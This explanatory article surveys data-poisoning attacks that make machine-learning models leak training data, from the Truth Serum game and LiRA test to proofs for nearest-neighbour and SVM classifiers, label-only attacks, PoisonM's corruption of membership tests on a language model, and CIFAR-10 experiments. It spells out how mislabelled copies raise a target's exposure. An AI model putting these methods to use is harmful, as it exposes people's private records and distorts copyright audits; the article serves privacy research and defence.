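# Active inference attacks: data poisoning that makes models leak training data

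## How models leak training data, and what an attacker gains by adding data

An active inference attack is a privacy attack in which the attacker slips corrupted examples into a machine-learning model's training data, then queries the trained model to learn about other people's records in that data. The name comes from *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) and is unrelated to active inference, the neuroscience theory of how brains perceive and act. The attack worked in the paper's experiments on image classifiers, tables of personal data and language models.

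Many people can add data to a training set. Anyone who puts up a web page can do it if a crawler later collects the page, and so can a hospital that pools its records with another hospital's. The people who train a model seldom publish the data, but someone who can only query the model can still look for signs that a particular example was in the training set. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each training example, so the model tends to do a little better on those examples than on new ones.

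### What a finished model gives away

In a passive attack, the attacker queries or inspects a model without having interfered with its training. The most basic passive attack is membership inference, deciding whether a given record was in the training set. Suppose a hospital trains a model to work out drug doses, using the records of patients with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the set learns that the neighbour has the disease. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, adapted this problem from older research on whether one person's data was in a pool when only statistics about the pool were public. They attacked models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from shopping records, without knowing what algorithm either service used. Their median accuracy was 94% against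 Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to infer an unknown feature. For example, someone who knows most of a colleague's answers to a staff survey might query a model trained on the survey to infer the one answer the colleague kept private. A correct guess doesn't necessarily mean the model leaked training data. If a model has learned a real correlation between, say, age, job and drinking, anyone can use it to guess about people who never took the survey, and Shokri and colleagues argued that the maker of a useful model cannot prevent this. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) therefore counted only how much better the attacker does on people in the training set than on people from the general population.

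Training-data extraction recovers the content itself. For example, an email program might complete "my social security number is" with a stranger's number. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a language model of about 600,000 parameters on the combined text. Given the first two to four digits, the model supplied the rest. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 1,800 candidate passages from OpenAI's GPT-2 and confirmed that over 600 were verbatim training text. One contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

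GPT-2 was an important test because it barely overfitted. Its loss on training text was only about 10% below its loss on new text, and many people had assumed that such a model would leak little. Yeom and colleagues had already shown in theory that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible but isn't necessary.

(Property inference goes after a statistic of the whole training set instead, such as the share of women in it. Poisoning helps there too.)

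### Poisoning, and its older aims

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what the trained model does. It predates the privacy attacks above, at least in machine learning. Researchers had tried it on simple anomaly detectors since 2006, and Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, extended it to a standard type of classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. They took the threat seriously because an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but can often supply new entries, as when security researchers collect malware samples from the web to train a detector. Biggio and his colleagues gave an image of a handwritten digit a false label, then changed its pixels step by step in whatever direction most increased the classifier's errors. One such image in a training set of 100 raised the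 error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

By 2022 poisoners had three established aims. The first was to lower accuracy across the board, for example by making a spam filter so useless that its owner switches it off. The second was to cause a targeted error, such as letting one particular message through a filter that otherwise works. The third was to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes errors on demand, so that any message containing an odd phrase passes. None of these aims involves learning what is in the training set. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), who were working on the same idea as Tramèr and colleagues at the same time, also observed in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* that most research had treated poisoning and privacy attacks separately. Official classifications still do. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote a taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*,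 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the OECD's summary of it lists poisoning and privacy as separate classes of attack on predictive models.

Research on poisoning and research on leakage were not entirely separate before 2022. Auditors had used poisoned records to measure how much a training method leaks, but they measured only the leakage of those records, which were their own. Other researchers had attacked other people's data, but with much stronger powers, such as control of the training code or participation in a training process shared by many parties. One earlier group had poisoned data to learn statistics of a training set. The 2022 work was new in combining a specific victim with a weak attacker, who adds some data and then has no further role in training.

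People who work on computer security had less reason to be surprised. *Truth Serum* cites a textbook rule of that field, that privacy is impossible without integrity, and gives cases where someone who could tamper with data ended up reading it. In a padding oracle attack, the attacker alters an encrypted message and sends it on. The recipient's software reacts differently depending on whether the altered message still ends in well-formed filler (the padding), and the attacker can recover the full text from enough of these reactions. Compression leaks affect web traffic that a server compresses before encrypting. The attacker gets their own text into the same stream as the victim's secret, and when that text matches part of the secret, the data compresses better and the encrypted message is shorter. Some past browsers also had a flaw that let an attacker send a victim crafted emails and then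 read the victim's other emails. Of these, the compression leak seems most similar to poisoning, because the attacker's material and the victim's are processed together and the attacker sees only a summary of the result. The large difference is that an attacker on a web connection can keep injecting new guesses after checking the length each time, while someone who poisons a training set adds data only once.

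### The privacy game

Cryptographers define security with a game in which a challenger holds a secret and an adversary tries to guess it. A system is secure if no adversary does much better than chance. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such games in machine learning, traces their use in the field to a 2016 paper on attribute inference. The game in *Truth Serum* is more general than most. Both players know the data distribution, the training algorithm, and a list of the secret's possible values, which the paper calls the universe. The game then proceeds as follows.

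1. The challenger draws a training set *D* and, separately, picks a target *z* at random from the universe.
2. The challenger trains a model on *D* together with *z*.
3. The adversary queries the model as they please.
4. The adversary names one value from the universe, and wins if it is *z*.

The poisoned game adds one move between the first and second steps. The adversary hands over a set of examples they made, and the challenger trains on *D*, *z* and these examples together. The adversary sees neither *D* nor the choice of *z* beforehand, cannot watch the training, and can add examples only once. The examples can be anything, however implausible, and can number from one to as many as *D* contains. Tramèr and colleagues allowed this because they wanted to know the worst case first. It overstates what an attacker can do in practice because, as Chen and colleagues point out, many developers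 have people label the data that a crawler brings in, and filter out examples whose labels look wrong.

The same game can describe different attacks by changing the universe. For membership inference, the universe has two elements, the target record and "no record", so the adversary guesses whether the challenger trained on *D* alone or on *D* plus the record. For attribute inference, it contains the target record and its alternative versions, which differ only in the unknown feature. For extraction, it contains every value the secret could have, such as the million possible strings for a six-digit code.

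Blind guessing therefore succeeds half the time in the first case and one time in a million in the last, so raw success rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. Salem and colleagues prefer the adversary's advantage, (*s* − *G*) / (1 − *G*), where *s* is the attacker's success rate and *G* is the rate the attacker could reach without the model. If 67% of the people in a table are men, an attacker who always answers "male" is right 67% of the time without using the model. An attacker who uses the model and is right 80% of the time has an advantage of about 0.39.

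Salem and colleagues also find small flaws in the game. The two training sets in the membership version differ in size by one, which should hardly ever matter. A more serious flaw is that the rules keep the target from also appearing in *D* by chance. In related games, such a rule lets an adversary win without consulting the model. In their example, one value makes up half of all draws from the distribution. That value is almost certain to be in any training set, so if non-members cannot match members, an adversary who is shown it can safely answer "member". The distortion is presumably tiny for photographs or medical records, which seldom repeat exactly.

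### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio test

The game does not specify how the adversary should turn a model's answers into a guess. Yeom and colleagues tried the simplest rule for membership, which sets one threshold for all records and labels a record a member if its loss is below that threshold. This rule makes mistakes because some records are harder to classify than others. A model may classify a clear picture of a ship almost perfectly without having trained on it, and still do badly on a murky picture that it did train on.

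Shadow models deal with this. A shadow model is one that the attacker trains, on similar data and with a similar method, to learn how the victim's model would behave with and without the target. Shokri and colleagues, who introduced the technique, used shadow models to produce labelled examples of "member" and "non-member" behaviour and trained a further classifier on those. The test that later work on poisoning mostly builds on comes from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They called it LiRA, for likelihood-ratio attack, and it treats each target separately:

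1. Train many shadow models on random samples of data, half of them with the target included and half without.
2. Ask each one for its confidence *p* in the target's true label, and convert it to the score φ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Raw confidences pile up near 0 and 1. The scores spread out into something close to a bell curve.
3. Fit one normal (Gaussian) distribution to the scores of the models that had the target and another to the scores of those that did not. This takes two means and two variances.
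4. Get the score of the victim's model, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve.
5. Declare the target a member if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which proves that among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, the likelihood-ratio test finds the most true cases. LiRA only approximates that test, because it reduces a whole model to one number and assumes a shape for that number's distributions.

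Suppose the scores average 6 for models trained with the target and 4 for models trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the victim's model scores 6.5. The first curve is then about 20 times as high as the second at that point, which is decent evidence of membership. If the averages were 6 and 5.9, the same score would give a ratio of about 1.06, and the attacker would learn almost nothing. The strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on the gap between the curves relative to their width, and hardly at all on the absolute level of the score.

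The attack requires a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their experiments. At six minutes per model for small images, that takes about 26 hours, though the same models can be used for many targets. An "offline" variant needs less computation because it trains only models without the target, then measures how unusual the victim model's score would be for a non-member. It found at most a fifth fewer members at the same low false-alarm rate. An attacker who has poisoned the victim's data adds the same poisoned examples to every shadow training set, so that the shadow models still resemble the victim model.

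### Measuring success when members are rare

Early papers reported an attack's accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues argued against this measure with an example of two attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, which is a serious breach for the users it identifies. The other is right 50.05% of the time about every user, which makes it practically worthless. Accuracy can also mislead in practice. On a standard image classifier, the single-threshold rule was 60% accurate overall, but it was right only 48% of the time about the 1% of images it was most confident were members.

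They proposed to fix the false-positive rate, the share of non-members whom the attack wrongly accuses, at some very low level such as 0.1%, and to report the true-positive rate, the share of real members it finds. Most later work follows them. The reason for insisting on so low a level becomes plain once members are rare. If a fraction π of the candidates are members, the attack's precision, meaning the share of its accusations that are correct, is

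π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

with TPR and FPR for the two rates. Take a million people of whom 1 in 1,000 is a member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack wrongly accuses 999 of the 999,000 non-members. With a true-positive rate of 7%, which is what LiRA managed against an unpoisoned image classifier in *Truth Serum*, it also finds 70 of the 1,000 real members, and about 6.5% of its accusations are correct. With a true-positive rate of 59%, the figure after poisoning, it finds 590, and precision rises to about 37%.

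That is a big improvement, but most accusations are still false. How much poisoning helps depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. An attacker who already thinks the target has a one in ten chance of being a member, perhaps because the target lives near the hospital that trained the model, gets 89% precision without poisoning and 98% with it. In a laboratory test where half the candidates are members, both attacks exceed 98% precision and the difference nearly disappears.

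The rates may also be optimistic. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested LiRA on models trained with the usual precautions against overfitting. They accept that LiRA is widely regarded as the best passive attack when the attacker can train enough shadow models. But on the image set CIFAR-10, its true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives fell from 10.3% to 2.7% with these precautions, and to 0.5% when the developer started from a model pre-trained on other images. At 0.5%, roughly one accusation in 200 would be right in the example above. They also found that attackers who must set the threshold from shadow models, without seeing the victim's data, often miss the intended false-positive rate. In one set-up that aimed for 0.001%, the average was 0.033%. So a passive attacker in practice probably does worse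 than the published baselines suggest, and any figure for how many times better an attack works with poisoning depends a good deal on the baseline.

Extraction needs another yardstick, because an attacker who gets a six-digit code on the third guess has done nearly as well as one who gets it on the first. The usual method is to plant a canary, an artificial secret such as "the random number is 281265017", in the training data, and then to rank every possible value of the secret by how likely the model finds it. *The Secret Sharer* defined exposure from the true secret's rank:

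exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank).

Exposure measures how much guessing the model saves an attacker. Without the model, an attacker must try about half of all possible values on average before finding the secret. With the model, they work down the ranked list, so the number of guesses equals the secret's rank. Exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first number to the second, apart from a constant of one bit that the definition drops, so each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed. A six-digit secret has a maximum exposure of log₂(1,000,000), about 19.9 bits, when it ranks first. A rank of 230, the median in one of the poisoning experiments in *Truth Serum*, gives 19.9 − 7.8, or about 12.1 bits. A secret ranked last has an exposure of zero.

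How much a given exposure reveals depends on the number of possible values, because the maximum exposure grows with that number. An exposure of 12 bits means nearly full disclosure of a four-digit PIN but rather little about a sixteen-digit card number. A secret can also rank high without the model generating it. In the nine-digit example above, the canary ranked first of a billion, but the most likely next digit after "the random number is" was 0, and the secret starts with 2. A user who just accepted the model's suggestions would have missed it. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses the same formula, separately measures whether the model produces the code.

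### Raising the target's influence

An attacker who adds copies of the target to make the model memorise it ends up worse off than with no poisoning at all, as Tramèr and colleagues explain. The copies are in the training set whether or not the victim's own record is. A model that has seen sixteen copies of a picture will be very confident about it, and adding the victim's record as a seventeenth makes no difference. In the likelihood-ratio test, both curves move towards high confidence and coincide, so the attacker can't use them to tell whether the record was in the training set.

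The attacker needs to raise the target's influence, which is how much including the target in training changes the model's behaviour on some input the attacker chooses. Most records have little influence. For example, adding a typical photograph of a horse barely changes a model trained on hundreds of other horse photographs. Outliers have more, because a model will hardly ever predict "cat" for a picture of a bird unless its training set included that picture with the label "cat". Passive attacks therefore succeed mostly against outliers like this.

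An attacker can't edit the target record, which belongs to someone else, but can make it an outlier by changing the data around it. For images, the attack in *Truth Serum* adds copies of the target, all with the same wrong label, so the model learns to predict that label. If the victim's correctly labelled record is also in the training data, it becomes the exception and shifts the model's prediction back towards the correct label.

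Tramèr and colleagues considered computing the best possible poison instead of devising it by hand, but judged this daunting. Earlier poisoning attacks had optimised their examples to shift one model's output on one input. This attack would have to maximise the difference between two distributions of models, those trained with the target and those trained without it. Chen and colleagues also gave up on direct optimisation, partly because their attacker never sees the clean data. They too settled on mislabelled examples, but their reasoning was different. To force the model to overfit, they mislabel pictures from an entire class, such as aeroplanes. General features of aeroplanes then no longer suffice to fit the training data, so the model has to pick up details of individual pictures. Their attack exposes a class rather than a chosen person.

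The influence account implies, more directly than the overfitting account does, that poisoning should most hurt people with ordinary records, who were safe only because their data resembled everyone else's. Passive attacks already find outliers, so poisoning adds little to their risk.

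## What has been proved about poisoning and membership

If poisoning works by raising a record's influence, it should be able to expose even a record that was previously undetectable. Tramèr's group proved this for two simple classifiers: k-nearest neighbours and, under stronger assumptions, linear support vector machines.

### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier does hardly any training. It stores its training set, and when someone queries an example, it finds the *k* most similar stored examples and returns their most common label.

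Suppose *k* = 3 and the target is a medical scan whose correct label is "healthy". In Tramèr and colleagues' attack, the attacker adds three examples: an exact copy of the scan labelled "healthy", an exact copy labelled "ill", and a slightly altered copy labelled "ill". After training, the attacker queries the model on the scan.

- If the victim's scan is in the training set, the three nearest examples are that scan and the two exact copies. "Healthy" wins by two votes to one.
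- If it isn't, the three nearest examples are the attacker's own. "Ill" wins by two votes to one.

The predicted label therefore reveals membership with certainty after a single query, without confidence scores. For a larger odd *k*, the attacker adds *k* − 1 exact copies, half with each label, and one mislabelled near neighbour. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the target exactly and knows some distance within which no other training example lies, so that the altered copy is the next closest. The attacker needs to know nothing else about the data. A trainer who deletes exact duplicates would defeat this version of the attack, because the victim's scan and the attacker's "healthy" copy are identical, but the attacker could use slightly altered copies instead.

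Certainty would be less impressive if a passive attacker could have had it too. Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked at "unused" points, which are training examples whose removal doesn't change the classifier's answer to any query. An example in the middle of a dense cluster is unused if the cluster has many more than *k* members, all with the same label, since its neighbours produce the same votes without it. The classifiers trained with and without such a point give identical answers, so no passive attacker who is limited to queries can beat a coin flip, however many queries they make. The poisoning attack still succeeds every time. For these points, poisoning creates a leak where there was none. (Someone who obtains the classifier itself doesn't need an attack, because it contains the whole training set.)

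### Support vector machines

The second proof concerns linear support vector machines, the classifiers that Biggio and colleagues poisoned in 2012. Such a classifier places its straight boundary to maximize the margin, the distance to the nearest training examples on either side. Those examples, called support vectors, alone determine the boundary, so a passive attacker can't tell whether the training data included an example that would not be a support vector.

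Tramèr and colleagues showed that one added example can force certain targets, which they call "protruding", to become support vectors. A target protrudes if some straight boundary between the two classes can slide, without tilting, past the target and no other example. A point deep inside its class doesn't protrude, nor does one on the side facing away from the other class. In data with many dimensions, almost every point lies on the outer surface of its class, which is necessary for protruding but not sufficient.

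The proof starts by shifting the boundary until it passes through the target. Let δ be the distance from this boundary to the nearest other example. The attacker places one example of the opposite class straight across the boundary, δ/2 from the target. If δ is 4 units, this example is 2 units from the target.

If the target is in the training set, the boundary has to pass between it and the added example, which are 2 units apart. The largest possible margin is 1 unit, with the boundary halfway between them, and the target is a support vector. If the target is absent, the boundary can move back at least as far as where the target would have been, so the margin is at least 2 units. The attacker queries points around the added example to measure its distance from the boundary. A distance of 1 unit means the target is a member, and 2 units or more means it is not.

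This result needs much stronger assumptions than the nearest-neighbour proof. The classes must be perfectly separable by a straight boundary, which is often not true of real data. The attacker must also know the entire training set except for whether it includes the target, whereas in the privacy game the attacker sees none of it.

In a small experiment in the same paper, the attacker had the model file and no single target. A support vector machine stores some of its training records, called support vectors, to make predictions, so anyone with the file can read them. Tramèr and colleagues trained on 2,000 clean pictures of two kinds of clothing plus 200 with flipped labels. The poisoning raised the number of clean pictures stored as support vectors from 121 to 512 for a linear model and from 176 to 642 for one with a curved boundary, so the file exposed more than a quarter of the clean pictures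 in each case.

### When the attacker sees only labels

Many deployed classifiers return a decision without a confidence score, as when a bank approves or refuses a loan. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Chameleon*, worked out the best possible membership attack in this setting when the training set contains *k* copies of the target with the same wrong label. (Here *k* counts poisoned copies and has nothing to do with neighbours.)

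Chaudhari and colleagues treat training as a random draw from all possible models, each equally likely before any data is seen. Each training example that a model gets wrong multiplies that model's probability by e^(−1/τ), where τ, the "temperature", sets how random training is. At τ = 0.5, the value they use, each mistake makes a model about 7.4 times less likely. Their strongest assumption is that the label a poisoned model gives the target depends only on the target's own record and the poisoned copies, not on the rest of the training set. They base this on the finding in *Truth Serum* that different models trained with the same poison gave a target very similar scores.

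Under these assumptions the possible labels compete. A model that gives the target its true label gets all *k* poisoned copies wrong. One that gives it the poisoned label gets only the victim's record wrong, if that record is there at all. Any other label is wrong for everything. With *C* classes, and *m* equal to 1 if the target is a member and 0 if not, the probability of the true label is

e^(−k/τ) / [e^(−m/τ) + e^(−k/τ) + (C − 2) e^(−(k+m)/τ)].

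The best attack treats the true label as evidence of membership. If that would produce too many false accusations, the attacker ignores some of the true labels at random, and if it would produce too few, the attacker accuses some other records at random. For ten classes and a false-positive rate of 5%, the formula gives these values:

| Poisoned copies | True label if member | True label if non-member | Best true-positive rate |
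|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 6.1% | 27% |
| 2 | 11% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.24% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.03% | 5.2% |

By the fourth copy the attack is practically worthless, since an attacker who accuses 5% of records at random, without looking at the model, also finds 5% of the members. The true label is still good evidence when it appears, because it is about seven times as likely for a member as for a non-member, up from five times after one copy. But it almost never appears, because the attacker's copies outweigh the victim's single record. This is less of a problem for an attacker who sees confidence scores, since the score can shift without the label changing.

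The best number of copies also depends on the false-positive rate the attacker accepts. At a rate of 0.1%, the same formula gives three copies as the best number, but the attack then finds only 0.7% of members.

The theory explains why too much poison weakens the attack better than it shows that the first poisoned copy helps. With no poison and ten classes, the formula implies that a model labels an unfamiliar picture correctly one time in ten, as if it had learned nothing from its other pictures. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions fail in this case. The evidence that a little poison improves label-only attacks is therefore experimental. Their own attack improved at first, then got worse as they added more copies.

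### Turning a membership test against itself

In all of these attacks, the attacker wants to determine membership correctly. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) considers an attacker who poisons data so that someone else's membership test gives the wrong answer. For example, an author might plant text that makes a model appear to have trained on a novel its developer had excluded, and then sue the developer.

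We can't say that a membership test is wrong without a definition of membership, and for text the definition is not obvious. If a training set contains a patient's record with two words changed, it seems unreasonable to call the original record a non-member. Some researchers have therefore proposed a looser definition, in which a text *x* is a member if the training set contains any text within a distance *r* of it. Mangaokar and colleagues tried four versions of this "neighbourhood". In the first, two texts are neighbours if they share a run of seven tokens (words or parts of words). In the second, they must be close in meaning according to a separate language model. The third is based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, and in the fourth only exact matches count.

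The PoisonM attack swaps training texts without changing whether the target is a member under the chosen definition. To make a non-member look like a member, it inserts texts that lie just outside the target's neighbourhood but affect the model much as the target would. To hide a member, it replaces the target's neighbours with texts that still count as neighbours but give the model little information about the target.

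Theorem 5.1 describes the consequence. Let the test's gap be its average score for the target when the target is a member minus its average score when it isn't. (This equals the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate minus one, added up over all possible thresholds.) Then

gap with poisoning + gap without poisoning ≤ δ*,

where δ* is the mapping error, a measure of how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the ones they stand in for. The proof compares scores after each swap. If the imitation is good, a hidden member scores about as low as a clean non-member, and a faked member scores about as high as a clean member. Subtracting one from the other gives the clean gap with its sign reversed, plus the errors.

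Suppose a test averages 0.7 for members and 0.5 for non-members, a gap of 0.2. With perfect imitation, the gap under poisoning is at most −0.2, so the test scores non-members higher than members on average. A test with a larger clean gap would be reversed by more. With a mapping error of 0.4, the theorem only limits the poisoned gap to at most 0.2, the same as the clean gap, so it doesn't guarantee that poisoning weakens the test. The theorem doesn't prove that good imitations exist. It also assumes the attacker can replace every neighbour of the target in the training set, but someone who can only add web pages can't remove the old ones. This limitation matters a lot for hiding members and little for faking them.

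Mangaokar and colleagues tested the attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 Wikipedia passages mixed with 500 texts from another collection, the members, and held back 500 more texts from that collection as non-members. They planted one poison for each member and ten for each non-member. They measured each test by its AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With the seven-token definition, the test that did best on clean data, which compares the model with a second model, fell from 0.647 to 0.089. A test based only on the model's loss fell from 0.587 to 0.252. The effect was weaker with the edit-distance definition, where the same two tests fell to 0.337 and 0.430. As the theorem suggests, the tests that worked best on clean data tended to be among the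 worst after poisoning.

These numbers partly reflect the definitions of membership. Under the seven-token rule, PoisonM hides a member by inserting seven of its tokens into an unrelated text. If a test then returns "non-member", the rule counts that as an error, but most people would probably agree with the test. Under exact matching, the planted non-members are copies of the target with a single token changed, so a high score for the target seems quite reasonable. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that these tests don't measure membership under any definition proposed so far, but weaker evidence that an attacker can make a model appear to know a work it has learned nothing about.

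### Membership tests as evidence of training

The difficulty matters most in copyright disputes, where a test's result might be used as evidence that a developer trained on somebody's work. Such tests have problems even without poisoning. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that a claimant must show a low false-positive rate, which requires knowing how the same model would have behaved if it hadn't been trained on the work. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to find out. Comparing the work with others that certainly weren't in the training data doesn't solve this, because publishing a work changes the rest of the web. A model trained on reviews and encyclopaedia articles about the Harry Potter books, but not on the books themselves, would still assign their text a higher probability than a version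 whose hero was called Leo Osborne. The reviews affect the test much as PoisonM's planted non-members do, although nobody planted them to deceive.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spillover in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They inserted documents, picked by coin flip from matched pairs, into the data for a late stage of training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They then repeated that stage and compared the result with the official model, which was trained on the same data without the insertions. The retrained model assigned higher probability even to scientific papers they had not inserted, and this increase was larger than the additional increase for papers they had inserted. Their main test detected only 3.8% of documents seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1%, even with a nearly perfect comparison model, which no claimant would have.

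Pooling many documents works much better. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. But pooling does not protect against poisoning. When Mangaokar and colleagues ran a pooled test, again with the seven-token rule, poisoning raised the p-value for true members from 0.007 to 0.999 and lowered it for non-members from 0.952 to below 0.001. The attacker had to plant poison for every document in the pool, which would take a lot of work for a large archive.

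A developer can also weaken membership tests by paraphrasing texts before fine-tuning a model on them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found that this made nine tests less accurate while leaving the model about as useful. They conclude that the tests are insufficient evidence on their own, and note that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US ruling on training with books, relied instead on documents and the company's admissions.

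Zhang and colleagues do offer some methods they consider sound. In one, a publisher adds a canary, such as a random nine-digit number, to an article and later checks how highly the model ranks it among the billion possible numbers. If the model never trained on it, the number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top thousand. This calculation needs no retraining, but it assumes that the number could have reached the model only through the article. If someone copies the number onto another page, a developer who never trained on the article can fail the test. A claimant who can get the model to reproduce long passages of the article has stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce them by chance.

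### Deep networks

None of the exact poisoning attacks above covers the deep networks behind most current AI systems. The nearest result involves no poisoning. In *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024) proved that for certain two-layer networks, the size of the output is the same for every training example and much smaller for new ones, so a single query reveals membership with high probability. The proof requires training to have reached a particular kind of solution, and the data to have so many dimensions and so few examples that any two examples are almost at right angles to each other. They saw similar behaviour in experiments with deeper networks, but didn't prove it.

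Tramèr and colleagues doubt that anyone could make a training record as decisive for a deep network as the tie-breaking scan. Training is partly random, for example in the network's starting values, so two networks trained on the same data can disagree about the same picture. Including the target makes some answers more likely without guaranteeing any of them, and researchers have to measure the size of that change by experiment.

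## Membership inference experiments on poisoned image classifiers

Much of the experimental evidence on deep networks comes from models that classify small photographs. Tramèr and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes such as "ship", "horse" and "cat". They repeated the tests on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of photographs but 100 classes.

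### Attacking a single photograph

The attacker adds 1 to 16 copies of the target photograph to the training data, all with the same randomly chosen wrong label. After training, the attacker runs the likelihood-ratio test on the model's confidence in the correct label.

Tramèr and colleagues picked 250 targets at random and trained 128 networks, each on a random half of the photographs plus all the poison, so about half of the networks trained on any given target with its correct label. They treated each network in turn as the victim and used the other 127 as shadow models.

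With eight copies of each target, the true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A single copy raised it 1.75-fold, to about 12%. On CIFAR-100, where the passive attack was already stronger, poisoning raised the rate from 22% to 69%. The improvement looks even larger at a fixed true-positive rate. To find half of the members on CIFAR-10, a passive attacker must wrongly flag 24% of non-members, while one who has poisoned the data flags only 0.05%. On CIFAR-100, the false-positive rate falls from 2.5% to 0.025%.

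Eight photographs make up about 0.03% of a training set of 25,000. But Tramèr and colleagues attacked all 250 targets at once to save computation, so the training data contained up to 4,000 mislabelled photographs, and the networks' accuracy on new photographs fell from 92% to 88%, which a developer might well notice. An attacker with one target would presumably do far less damage, provided the attack works as well on a single target. The similar results with only 50 targets suggest that it does, as does the finding that the poison did not make photographs other than the targets any easier to identify.

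One photograph of a ship illustrates how the poison affects a model's confidence. Without poison, networks that had trained on the photograph were between 99.99% and 100% confident that it showed a ship. Networks that had not trained on it were between 99.98% and 100% confident, because they had learned what ships look like from other photographs. These ranges overlap almost completely, so a test can do little to tell the two groups apart. When the training data included 16 mislabelled copies of the photograph, confidence fell to between 0.4% and 28.5% for networks that had also trained on the correctly labelled original, and to between 0% and 2.4% for those that had not. With the poison, any confidence above 2.4% therefore points to membership.

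Both groups of networks now recognise this ship poorly, but that doesn't matter to the attacker, because the victim's record has gained an influence it lacked before.

### What the attack depends on

The influence account implies that poisoning should help most against ordinary photographs. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by finding the 5% of photographs on which the passive attack did worst and the 5% on which it did best. They then trained new networks, so that photographs placed in either group by luck would not distort the result. For the hardest photographs, four mislabelled copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1%, no better than guessing, to 43%. For the easiest, the passive attack already found 73% of members, and poisoning made little difference.

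This is probably the most important result in the paper for anyone whose data is in a training set. An attacker who can add four examples removes most of the protection that an unremarkable medical record has against passive attacks, which mainly expose outliers. Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that privacy tests that measure leakage on typical records may underestimate what a small amount of poison could expose.

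The choice of wrong label matters little as long as all the copies share it. Labels chosen at random worked slightly better than the most plausible wrong label (say, "truck" for a car) or the least plausible. Giving four copies four different wrong labels made the attack much worse, and at low false-positive rates it did worse than an attack without poisoning. The model then spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes, and one correctly labelled record hardly changes that.

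Tramèr and colleagues also tried altering both the photograph and its label. They added noise to the copies, or rotated and shifted them. In another variant, they adjusted the pixels to make other networks as confident as possible in the correct label, then mislabelled the result, hoping it would disturb the model more. All of these did worse than mislabelled copies of the unaltered photograph. The researchers left open whether someone could design a better poison.

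An attacker who lacks the exact photograph can still attack with a different picture of the same object. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by matching each target with the most similar other photograph in CIFAR-10, using CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers describing their content. The pairs often showed the same object from a different angle or at a different scale. The attacker never saw the target and used the similar photograph both to make the poison and to query the model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the true-positive rate by a factor of less than 1.6, both for the passive attack and with four poisoned copies. However, a real attacker may not have a picture as close to the target as the nearest of 50,000.

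Poisoning also nearly removes the need for shadow models. A passive attacker needs them because some photographs are harder to classify than others. Adding sixteen mislabelled copies of each target lowers the model's confidence on all of them to a similar range, so one threshold works for nearly every target. With a single threshold and no shadow models, the attack found 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.1% of members without poisoning.

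This makes the attack much cheaper, since training even one copy of a large model can cost more than an attacker can afford. The attacker still has to choose the threshold without knowing which photographs are members. They could presumably do this by poisoning decoys in the same way, using photographs of their own that they know are not in the victim's data.

### Limiting how much one example counts

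The attack relies on the victim's record strongly affecting the model, so an obvious defence is to limit any single example's effect. Tramèr and colleagues tried loss clipping, which caps each example's loss during training.

The usual loss for a classifier is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the model's confidence in the example's label. An example that the model gives 1% confidence has a loss of about 4.6. With a cap of 1, the training program scales this loss down to 1, so the example has roughly a fifth of its normal influence on the model. In a poisoned model, the mislabelled copies are consistent with each other and the model soon fits them, so their losses are low and the cap does not affect them. The victim's correctly labelled record has a high loss, so the cap weakens its influence, which is what the attacker hopes to detect.

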